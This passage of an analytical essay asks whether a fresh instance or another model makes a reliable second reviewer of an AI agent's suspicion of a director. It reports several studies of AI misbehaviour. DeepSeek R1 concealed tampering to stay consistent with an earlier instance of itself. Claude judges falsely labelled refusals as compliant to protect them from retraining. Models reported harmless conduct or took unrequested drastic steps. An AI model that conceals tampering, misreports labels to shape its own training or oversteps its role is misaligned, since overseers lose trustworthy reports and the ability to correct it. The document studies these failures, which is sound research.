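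Khullar and colleagues concluded that stating who wrote an action has little effect on how a judge rates it. Their ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whatever the prompt said about authorship. But as a share of the scale, that is close to the shift that Chae and colleagues measured. Stating who wrote an action probably biases a judge slightly, while seeing the action in its own earlier turn can bias it much more.

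Self-review also affects models differently. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite outcomes when Claude and OpenAI's Codex reviewed their own drafts. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that Claude had already checked more of its work while writing, so a second look added less. Similarly, if an agent has already tested its suspicion against several innocent explanations, another instance of the same model may add little.

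### Records, summaries and the identity of the accuser

A new instance that reads the first instance's summary instead of the records can repeat the first one's mistake, as the earlier voting example showed. Song describes a pilot in which one instance did the work, a second verified it and a third directed the process. When the later instances could see the earlier conclusions, they only confirmed those conclusions.

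Reviewers may do worse when they see the original assignment. In Song's first experiment, reviewers in a new session scored 23.8% when they saw the request that had produced the work and 28.6% when they didn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. With reviewers from other companies, withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for two Gemini models and barely changed it for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether those gains were significant. For the payments, this would mean leaving out an instruction such as "look for signs of fraud" and asking only what the records show.

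The reviewer may also respond differently if it learns that a copy of itself has already taken a position. Aditya and Gerson gave several models a simple maths test and asked them to report anything suspicious about it. Each model found a note whose writer admitted tampering with the test and gave an ethical reason for it. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier instance of the same model, compared with 7.4% when it came from an employee.

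R1's written reasoning often contained the argument that it was the same model and should therefore act consistently. The researchers considered whether R1 might trust a note more when it came from itself, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions. Repeatedly resampling its reasoning to keep out sentences about the earlier instance reduced concealment from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences were only part of the cause.

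The reason for the tampering also mattered. When the earlier instance said it had tampered for fun, R1 concealed this in only one of 86 runs. Concealment fell sharply when the researchers removed a line in the note where the earlier instance said it hoped to be understood, or replaced that line with an invitation to decide independently.

R1 was unusual, because changing the source from an earlier instance to an employee cut concealment by at most half in the other models, and DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes sided more readily with the employee. The experiment also tested concealment rather than the kind of reporting an agent does when it flags the director. Still, a message such as "an earlier instance of you concluded that this director is stealing, and hopes you will see why" would give a model like R1 a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the payments.

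Attributing the suspicion to a different AI can also bias the review, since Chae and colleagues' judges marked down work attributed that way. The simplest solution is to name no accuser. The question should also leave out what will happen after the verdict, because telling models how a label would be used strongly swayed them in Lynch and colleagues' tests. If the file contains three payments to a director's firm, the new instance can still guess why somebody is asking, but it won't know which answer its predecessor gave.

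### Evidence that a new instance doesn't have

Leaving out the session can also remove real evidence. Suppose the director really is stealing, and at step 12 he wrote to the agent, "Put these through as rent and I'll sort out a lease later." If the case file contains only the bank entries, the firm's registration and an empty contracts folder, the new instance might reasonably answer that the records aren't enough to tell. If the director then uploads a backdated lease, the new instance might clear him altogether, overruling the first instance's correct suspicion.

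Song's figures are consistent with a loss of this kind. Reviewers in the original session found 18% of the errors that depended on how someone would use the work, while reviewers given only the work in a new session found 13%. Song did not test this difference for significance.

Requiring both instances to agree before raising an alarm could miss many more real frauds. Suppose the first instance recognises 90 of 100 real frauds, and that in 20 of those the decisive evidence is in the conversation but not in the case file. If the new instance confirms 90% of the other 70 but only 10% of these 20, 65 frauds lead to an alarm, 25 fewer than with the first instance alone. The rule would have to prevent enough false accusations to justify missing those 25.

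Missing knowledge can also cause new false alarms. When Song used other companies' models as reviewers, 136 of their 1,995 false findings were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer had no information about it. A new instance that has not been told about a recent reorganisation might similarly report a real subsidiary as fictitious.

A better case file would include, word for word, everything that other people wrote and the tools returned, but leave out the agent's own remarks. Huang and colleagues found that models depend more on users' messages than on their own earlier answers, which supports keeping the former and omitting the latter. Fixed software should assemble the file so that the agent's suspicion can't influence the choice of records. The file would be longer, and other people's replies to the agent could still reveal its suspicion.

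When the two instances disagree, people shouldn't automatically accept the new one's verdict. They can ask each instance which records its verdict depends on and compare the lists. If the first instance cites the director's message and the second never saw it, adding the message to the file and giving the file to a third instance would test whether the message explains the disagreement. If both cite the same three payments and the same empty folder, the first instance's verdict is more likely to have come from drift or chance.

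## Experiments on people who judge the same case twice

Psychologists and forensic scientists measured what people gain from judging a case again years before anyone tried this with language models. Asking someone the same question again is much like resampling. The closest human equivalent of a clean-context review is giving an expert an old case they no longer recognise.

### Guessing the same number twice

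In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess at every answer. They asked 255 people immediately and another 173 three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues registered their methods in advance and repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 psychology students in the immediate group and 140 in the three-week group.

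The table gives the mean squared error, which is the gap between guess and truth in percentage points, squared and averaged. The first three columns of figures for both experiments come from Steegen and colleagues' paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Experiment and timing of the second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Share of error that more guesses would not remove |
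|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 70% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 | 55% |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 80% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 | 69% |

In every group, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, although the second guesses were worse than the first. In the original experiment, averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 8% when the second guess came immediately and by 18% when it came three weeks later. In the replication, the reductions were 8% and 10%, and chance could easily explain the difference between them. Waiting significantly increased the gain over the second guess in the replication, but not in the original. Steegen and colleagues therefore consider the evidence for an extra benefit from waiting mixed.

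The last column comes from splitting the error as Hägele and colleagues did for models. Averaging two guesses halves the part of the error that varies between them and leaves the part they share. If $M$ is the average error of a single guess, $A$ is the error of the average of two guesses, and $S$ is the shared part, then $A$ lies halfway between $M$ and $S$, so $S = 2A - M$. For the 255 people who guessed again at once, $M$ is 596.5 and $A$ is 508, so $S$ is 419.5, or 70% of $M$. The percentages are rough because the calculation assumes that later guesses would behave like the first two, but most of the error in all four groups would remain however many guesses were averaged.

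Asking another person for a guess helps more than guessing again yourself, because the other person makes different mistakes. Vul and Pashler estimated that guessing again immediately helps about a tenth as much as asking someone else, and guessing again three weeks later about a third as much. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found that averaging even a large number of one person's estimates is hardly ever better than averaging two estimates from different people.

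Skill can remove the benefit of averaging one's own repeated answers. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging a person's own answers improved accuracy at first. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer every time. Averaging their own answers then no longer helped, although averaging across people still did. Resampling likewise adds little when a model returns the same verdict in almost every sample.

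### Assuming that the first answer was wrong

A person can also try to make the second guess different on purpose. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), 101 students dated 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Their first guesses were typically about 130 years off. The researchers then asked 51 of them just to guess again. They told the other 50 to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and make a new estimate.

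Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for students who just guessed again and by 4.1 points for those who questioned their first answer. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points. The instructions to question the first answer helped 36 of the 50 students who received them, but 12 did worse.

The gain from averaging depends largely on whether the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either. Students' two guesses fell on opposite sides 7.9% of the time when they simply repeated the task and 13.6% when they questioned their first answer. Guesses by two different students fell on opposite sides 17.6% of the time.

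The two groups also had different incentives. Students who questioned their answers could win a prize based on the better of their two guesses, while the others' prize depended on one guess picked at random. The first incentive might have encouraged bolder second guesses, so Herzog and Hertwig offered it to 50 more students without instructing them to question their answers. These students gained only 0.7 points.

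Critics also objected that the measure of accuracy depended on how often people gave the same answer twice. When they used measures that avoid this, they found no difference between the two sets of instructions. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024) reports that researchers still disagree about how to measure such gains and how robust they are.

The technique only partly applies to a suspicion. If an agent puts the chance that the director is stealing at 60% and later at 90%, the two figures can't fall on opposite sides of the truth, because he either is stealing (100%) or isn't (0%). But they can fall on opposite sides of the figure that Dietrich and List's ideal observer would give after reading the same file, so averaging them could still produce a better reading of the evidence. If the agent gives a yes-or-no verdict, telling it to assume that it was wrong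 just gives it the opposite verdict. Asking which innocent explanation it may have missed would be closer to what the students did.

### Fingerprint examiners and a misleading story

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American with no connection to the attack. Several other experts confirmed the match, and Mayfield was arrested before the mistake was discovered.

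In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the case to test five experienced examiners. Each had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had got wrong, but asked the examiner to ignore this and judge only the prints.

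Four of the five examiners changed their conclusion. Three now said that the prints definitely did not match, and one said that there was too little information to decide.

Five people are too few to estimate how common this is. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96% (Wilson interval). Dror and colleagues defend the small sample by saying that they could test only a few examiners without the examiners knowing. They add that even if they had tested ten times as many and nobody else had changed a conclusion, about one examiner in ten would still have been vulnerable. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many examiners would have changed their conclusions without the story.

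A presentation on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, raises the small sample and the unusual story as possible objections. It answers them with a second study by Dror and Charlton from the same year. *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (Charlton, 2011) gives the full results of that second study. Six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Four pairs came with ordinary but misleading information, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The other four came with none.

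The examiners changed 4 of 24 conclusions when they had misleading information and 2 of 24 when they didn't. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites the first result, 17%, as an early demonstration of bias, but the 8% without misleading information matters just as much. If the information had no effect, six changes would split at least this unevenly by chance about two thirds of the time. One examiner made three of the six changes.

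In these two studies, all four changes after misleading information turned a match into a non-match or an undecided case. None of the 12 pairs that came with a hint of guilt, such as a confession, went from non-match to match. The only change in that direction happened without any misleading information. The studies therefore show experts dropping correct matches after hearing a reason to doubt them, but they give no example of a hint of guilt producing a false match, which is the error that would harm an innocent director.

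Researchers have since found similar effects well beyond fingerprint analysis. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review in which Cooper and Meterko counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, although it describes the field as still in its infancy.

### How often examiners change their minds anyway

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) supply the missing comparison in a much larger study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They had 72 examiners each rejudge 25 pairs of prints that the same examiner had judged seven months before. They did not tell the examiners that the pairs were repeats, and they gave them no story about the case. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their non-matches, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

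These figures can be used to estimate how often the result with five examiners would occur by chance. If each examiner had an 11% chance of changing a match for no particular reason, at least four of the five would do so in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. For comparisons that examiners had rated difficult, the chance of changing a match was 31%, and at that rate at least four would do so in about 3.5% of experiments. The Mayfield story therefore probably changed some conclusions. The effect of the more ordinary information in the second study remains uncertain.

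Examiners contradicted themselves almost only on pairs that also divided their colleagues. Examiners had all agreed on whether the prints were good enough to declare a match for 257 of the 389 pairs from the same finger. When they saw the pairs again, at least one examiner changed their answer on two of those 257 pairs and on 44 of the other 132. A changed answer is therefore a good sign that a case is hard, as it was when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared chatbot answers.

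The study also measured how often a second look corrected mistakes. When the examiners again saw 226 pairs that they had wrongly declared a non-match, they repeated the error on 68 (30%), correctly declared a match on only 47, and reached no conclusion on 111. They also made new errors, wrongly declaring a non-match on 24 of 792 other same-finger pairs where they had avoided that mistake the first time.

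Examiners repeated 30% of their own wrong non-matches, whereas a different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. Much of this difference arose because some examiners made far more of these errors than others, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more reliable than the person who had made the mistake.

False matches, the closest equivalent to a false alarm about the director, were very rare. Examiners made six in the first round, each on a different pair. Four of these pairs were shown again to the same examiner, and nobody repeated the error. Two examiners correctly declared a non-match and two reached no conclusion. This suggests that the errors were due to chance and that judging the case again can remove them, but with only four cases, the true rate at which examiners repeat a false match could be as high as 49%.

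### Judging the trace before seeing the suspect

Even information that examiners need can mislead them. They have to see the suspect's fingerprint eventually, but if they see it too early, they may look for its features in the smudged print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) explains that an official inquiry found this circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, and that the FBI's laboratory adopted a stricter order of work partly in response.

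Charlton tested the effect with 20 examiners and ten traces. Each examiner counted the distinctive points, such as places where a ridge ends or splits, in five traces shown alone and five shown beside the matching print. They counted an average of 12.7 points in a trace shown alone and 10.1 in one shown beside the matching print. For one trace, the average fell from 20.1 to 10.8. Examiners may have stopped counting once they had enough points for a match. An earlier study with students had found no such effect. Charlton's experiment measured the number of points counted rather than whether examiners reached correct conclusions, so it doesn't establish that hiding the suspect's print prevents errors.

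Forensic scientists developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the trace alone and records what it shows, then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the examiner always considers the evidence itself before the suspect or any theory of the crime. Charlton would let examiners revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print, as long as they keep the original and document when and why they changed it.

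An expanded version covers all kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) gives three criteria for deciding what an expert should see first: how relevant the information is, how objective it is and how strongly it could bias the expert. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

For the three payments, software could first give a new instance the bank entries and the list of contracts, and have it record which explanations fit and which documents would distinguish between them. The software could then reveal that the firm is registered at a director's home. If the instance had listed rent as an explanation and now dropped it, the record would show that the address alone caused the change. The software would share anyone else's suspicion last, if at all.

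Software can enforce this order more strictly than a laboratory can, because an instance has no colleagues who might informally tell it about the case. But an instance's first answer stays in its context and can influence the next one. A separate instance could judge the file at each stage to avoid this.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

People can't forget a case on demand. Vul and Pashler waited three weeks to weaken the memory of the first guess, and Dror and colleagues relied on a gap of about five years. A new instance of the AI has no memory of the first session, so a clean-context review removes the influence of an earlier answer more completely than any delay does for a person.

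But people do more than forget between two attempts. Three weeks later, they may recall different facts or have learned new ones. Charlton suggests that examiners who contradicted themselves without being given misleading information may have done so because they had gained experience in the meantime. A new instance of an AI has the same weights as the first and no added experience. The larger gain after three weeks in the original guessing experiment, which is uncertain even for people, is therefore a poor guide to what a clean context would add.

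A new instance also lacks the main advantage of a second examiner, who may be more skilled than the person who made the mistake. Two instances of one model are equally prone to error when they read the same file, so in this respect a clean-context review is closer to one examiner looking again than to a second opinion.

The effect of misleading context is easier to study in a model, because its instances have identical weights. When an examiner reverses a judgment after five years, the cause could be the misleading story, new experience or chance. Researchers can give the same file to hundreds of new instances of a model, adding to half the copies a sentence that says the director has confessed. Nothing else differs systematically between the two groups, so a clear difference in their verdicts would have to come from that sentence.

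## Biases from training that a second instance shares

Lynch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in July 2026. They gave new instances the same transcripts to judge and changed one sentence about how the answer would be used. One result, discussed earlier, suggests that a model can treat a verdict as a way of acting. The full results also show how a leaning can recur across instances with no history.

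### Eighteen refusals

In each of the 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the person or business deploying it. In ten, it wouldn't help with experiments meant to cause distress in AI systems, and in eight it wouldn't work on the surveillance or political classification of citizens. A second model, the judge, had to label whether the first had complied, and the right label was always "non-compliant". The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same labels. The researchers accept that a reasonable person might dispute a handful of them.

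The prompt described the judge as an automated classifier in its developer's training pipeline. As described earlier, a truthful label would help train such refusals away in the standard version, and the false label would do so in the reversed version. A third version stated no consequence. The researchers made 90 calls per model for each version. For four of the models, they also tried deleting the line about the training pipeline.

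| Judge | Wrong labels when the truth would train refusals away | Wrong labels with no stated consequence | Wrong labels with no mention of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 51.1% |

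When the consequence was reversed, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7% and Opus 4.8's to 3.3%. This doesn't show that they read the transcripts more carefully, because the true label in the reversed version also protected the refusals. A judge biased toward protecting them would have chosen that label anyway.

Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels was 74.4% when it had enough tokens to finish. Under a tighter output limit the rate was 50.0%, because some calls ran out of tokens before giving the wrong label.

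### What a vote would have done

Each call sent the same prompt to an instance with no earlier session. The experiment therefore combined resampling with a clean context, but the errors persisted.

Lynch and colleagues don't give totals for each transcript, but if they divided the 90 calls evenly among the 18 transcripts, each had five. Under the standard prompt, Mythos Preview avoided the wrong label in only 13 calls. Preventing a wrong majority on a transcript takes at least three such calls, so 13 calls could have prevented one on at most four transcripts. A majority vote would have returned the wrong label on at least 14 of the 18 transcripts for Mythos Preview and at least 11 for Opus 4.8.

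The errors came from the weights and the question together, since leaving the consequence out of the question removed most of them. Mythos Preview still gave 25 wrong labels. If these were spread out so that no transcript had a wrong majority, voting would correct them all. If they were clustered so that eight transcripts had wrong majorities, voting would raise the error rate from 27.8% to 44%.

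In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, judges made the remaining mistakes by applying the definition too loosely, for example by counting a refusal as compliance with some higher instruction or safety norm. These mistakes don't seem to come from guessing at the consequence, since deleting the line about the training pipeline clearly changed the result only for Opus 4.7.

A stricter definition closed much of that gap. It counted any model that refuses, delays or questions an instruction as non-compliant, however ethical its reasons. Even with the consequence in the prompt, wrong labels fell to 6.7% for Mythos Preview and to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the other Claude judges. But Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to give one, and was right in only about 18%, while Opus 4.8 was right in 92.2%. In one call, Sonnet 4.6 found a new loophole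 by deciding that the "genuine operator" was Anthropic.

The researchers also tried the original definition with an official option to decline. Under the standard consequence, the Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the right label. Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 4.4% of calls, Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. GPT-5.5 never declined and was right 86.7% of the time.

For the three payments, this is a reason to define wrongdoing precisely and to allow "not enough to tell" as an answer. It also makes that answer harder to interpret, since a model might give it either because the lease is missing or to avoid consequences for the director.

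### How far the result carries

The same bias appeared in judges that had run a session before judging. Lynch and colleagues had an auditing agent run a whole simulated conversation with a model and then label the model's behaviour. When the correct label would lead to the refusal being trained away, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, the agents labelled all 30 runs correctly. Opus 4.6 erred more often here than in single calls and Sonnet 4.6 slightly less often, so the results don't clearly show that the session itself made much difference.

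In the single-call test, judges from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels under the standard prompt: 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the transcripts concern causes that Claude models tend to defend, so a different set of transcripts could produce a different ranking.

Labelling a refusal is also very different from detecting a crime. The judges could see everything that had happened, whereas an agent looking at the payments has to work from incomplete records. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 treated the label as a way to train its own future versions, and it would have no such stake in a case about a director's rent. The bias was also toward excusing another model's behaviour, so the result shows that new instances can share a bias but doesn't show that they share one toward accusing people.

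Judges from other developers can also change their ratings when told what the scores will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model rate 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. They added a sentence telling the judge either that low scores would get the answering model retrained or shut down, or that high scores would release it to millions of users. The largest shift was on subtly harmful answers. A small version of DeepSeek R1 rated 33.1% of them unsafe without the added sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores meant release, although the prospect of release ought to make a careful judge stricter.

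Of 72 comparisons, 58 showed more leniency or no change. The comparisons share the same baseline answers, so they are weaker evidence than 72 separate tests. Claude judges often wrote down their motive, but a keyword search found no mention of the consequence in any of the 4,560 judgments where DeepSeek R1 was given one. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because a panel of samples could share a bias that doesn't appear in the text.

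### Reports of harmless conduct

An experiment from October 2025 comes closer to a false alarm. It used Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic had just released, in which one AI simulates a workplace, a second works in it and a third scores the result. In one set of tests, the second AI got a routine job at a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files.

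In some versions, the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as the company releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Models sometimes tried to report it anyway.

Anthropic then removed one feature of the scenario at a time and compared seven models. The scores are average ratings, not percentages of runs. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at about 0.8, and GPT-5 lowest, at about 0.25. Removing the model's freedom to act independently lowered the scores most, bringing GPT-5 below 0.05. Removing the wrongdoing lowered them less, and by amounts that varied between models. If the models had been responding mainly to harm, one would expect removing the wrongdoing to lower the scores more.

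Anthropic says the models may have been following a narrative pattern. A model trained on many stories in which an employee finds a hidden memo has learned how those stories usually end. *Petri*, a summary of the technical report, lists suspicious phrases such as "The FDA cannot find out" as another influence, with measurable but inconsistent effects.

The model's reports of harmless conduct may have less damning explanations. Secrecy is some evidence of guilt, and a company that works hard to hide clean water may be hiding something else. The model might also have recognised the scenario as fiction and acted as the story seemed to require. Either way, a new instance with the same files would see the same cues. A majority vote across runs would help only in scenarios where the model reports the harmless conduct less than half the time.

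Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't repeat the clean-water test. It ran 181 scenarios on each model and found that GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps nobody had asked for. Making the scenarios more realistic reduced such steps in several models, but the transcripts showed that some models had missed evidence now mixed in with more mundane material. A drop in false reports can therefore mean that a model is missing more evidence rather than judging it better. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but a lower overall score wouldn't show how those models treat harmless conduct.

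### Whether a different model would make the same mistake

Gemini 3.1 Pro made 1 error in 90, compared with 77 for Mythos Preview, so a user might reasonably send the case file to another company's model, though this often helps only a little on questions of fact.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions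 at least one model had the right answer.

A vote among models can't select the right answer if none of them gives it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. The paper also proves that the average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine how often the whole group fails together. Faulty questions could account for some shared failures, as Ding's audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), acknowledges about six science questions that all four of the GPT and Claude models it compared failed.

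*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about two independent votes. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Panels of ten people were worth an estimated four to six independent votes.

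Against this, Tan and colleagues found that one model repeated only 9.6% of another's self-consistent errors. How much a second model helps depends on its own accuracy as well as on the overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both models accept the same false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

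Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. In the earlier example, one model raised about 200 false alarms on 9,980 innocent ledgers. If a second model with the same 2% error rate must agree before an alarm is raised, independent errors would leave 4 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models of the same family in one of their tests, 74 would remain, and with the 0.26 they measured across families, 55 would.

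A second model from a different family therefore removes more false alarms than one from the same family, if the two are equally accurate. If the model from the different family wrongly flags 4% of innocent ledgers, 79 false alarms remain, more than with the equally accurate model from the same family. This helps explain what Gorbett and colleagues found in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second model would do better to check its accuracy on similar cases than to look at who made it.

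Models from different companies can share moral leanings too. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment the colleague never gave. When the doctor reported this, ten models rated his concern for others higher, and his wish to harm the colleague lower, than human participants did. The ten included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 as well as older models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

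If somebody at the company had accused the director, a model from any of these developers might therefore judge the accuser more favorably than a person would. This was easy to change in one small model, Gemma 4 12B. In a similar story, it mentioned a hostile motive in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% when a sentence said the whistleblower had a grudge. A case file that quotes an accusation should include any known quarrel between the accuser and the accused.

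### When a leaning is a correct judgment

A bias from training can be reasonable. Many people would agree that a model should refuse to help with political surveillance. An experienced auditor closely checks payments to a director's own firm, because the director has an interest on both sides of the deal. If every instance shares that caution, their agreement may reflect good judgment.

But a sound value can produce a false report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have been right to refuse, but it did refuse, so "compliant" was the wrong answer. Lynch and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 handling the conflict better. As a coding agent with the same labelling job, it kept its objection out of its verdict, labelling the refusals accurately and then declining to help any further.

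One way to tell a judgment from a bias is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. *Judge AI* (2026) did this with a legal case from earlier experiments on federal judges and law students. Some versions of the case made a party more sympathetic without changing anything legally relevant. Sympathy swayed the judges but not the students or the language models. By that test, the models' formalism is an improvement, but anyone who thinks judges are right to soften the law for a sympathetic party would call it a defect, so the tester has to decide beforehand what should matter.

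The mislabelling fails such a test under almost any standard, because the labels changed when nothing but their use had changed. Adding a signed lease should change the verdict on the payments, but adding that the answer will go to the police should not.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for this test. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared several models with international surveys and found that the models shared a rather liberal outlook and portrayed most topics as more acceptable across cultures than people consider them. Larger and multilingual models did no better. Human opinion is also a fallible standard. Wu and Shi's story never establishes why the doctor spoke up, so we can't tell from the gap between people and models which of them is mistaken.

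Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no answer key, in which a model is given a claim and its exact opposite separately, for example that the director stole the money and that he did not. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their tests, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It can't expose a bias that leads a model to consistently accept the accusation and reject its opposite, which is the bias that matters most here.

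A trial on old, settled ledgers can reveal a bias that a second instance shares. Suppose an auditor gives a model 20 ledgers in which payments to a director's firm turned out to be honest rent. If the model's false-alarm rate on such ledgers were the overall 2%, it would flag three or more of them in only 0.7% of such tests, so three false alarms would be good evidence of a bias against directors. The auditor also needs ledgers in which the director really was stealing, since a model that clears everyone would raise no false alarms.

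## How the model fills gaps in ambiguous facts

Unlike an auditor who tests a model on settled ledgers, an agent working on a live ledger doesn't know which directors are stealing, and its case file may not contain enough to tell. In the payments case, the contracts folder holds no contract with the director's firm, and nothing explains why. The contract may never have existed, someone may have deleted it, or the company may keep its leases in another folder. To reach a verdict, an instance has to guess how likely each explanation is. That guess comes largely from the model's training, so other instances will tend to make the same one.

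A lot depends on this guess. Suppose that 1% of directors in such cases are stealing and that the folder is empty in 95% of those cases. Suppose also that every honest director has a lease, and that the company keeps it somewhere else with probability $h$. Given an empty folder, the chance of theft is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99h}$$

If companies keep one honest lease in 1,000 outside the contracts folder, the chance of theft is 91%. If they keep one in ten outside it, the chance is 9%, and at six in ten it is 1.6%. Nothing in the file gives this share, $h$. Eleven instances that all assume one in 1,000 will agree that the director is probably stealing, but their agreement doesn't show where this company keeps its leases.

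### Deciding without the missing fact

An instance could answer that the records are not enough to tell, but models often decide anyway. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, using the state's training materials. They withheld facts needed for a decision in 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". They gave every system they tested the relevant law and official guidance.

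With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 8% of the inconclusive cases as inconclusive, Gemini 3 recognised 15% and GPT-5.2 recognised 30%. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of the inconclusive cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant. The prompt asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention deferring, which probably made the results worse. Cases with only one missing fact were especially hard. Sonnet 4.5 recognised 7% of those, and the payments case is also missing only one fact.

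Voting across several lines of step-by-step reasoning barely helped GPT-5.2 recognise inconclusive cases. When the prompt allowed it to defer, it recognised 57% of them with a single line of reasoning and 58% with a consensus of several.

A checklist worked much better. One instance of Sonnet 4.5 listed the facts that the law required, a second looked for each of them in the case, and a third reviewed the result. This system was right on 89% of both the inconclusive and the complete cases. Giving GPT-5.2 detailed instructions to defer when facts were missing raised its score on inconclusive cases to 90%, but lowered it on complete cases from 85% to 68%.

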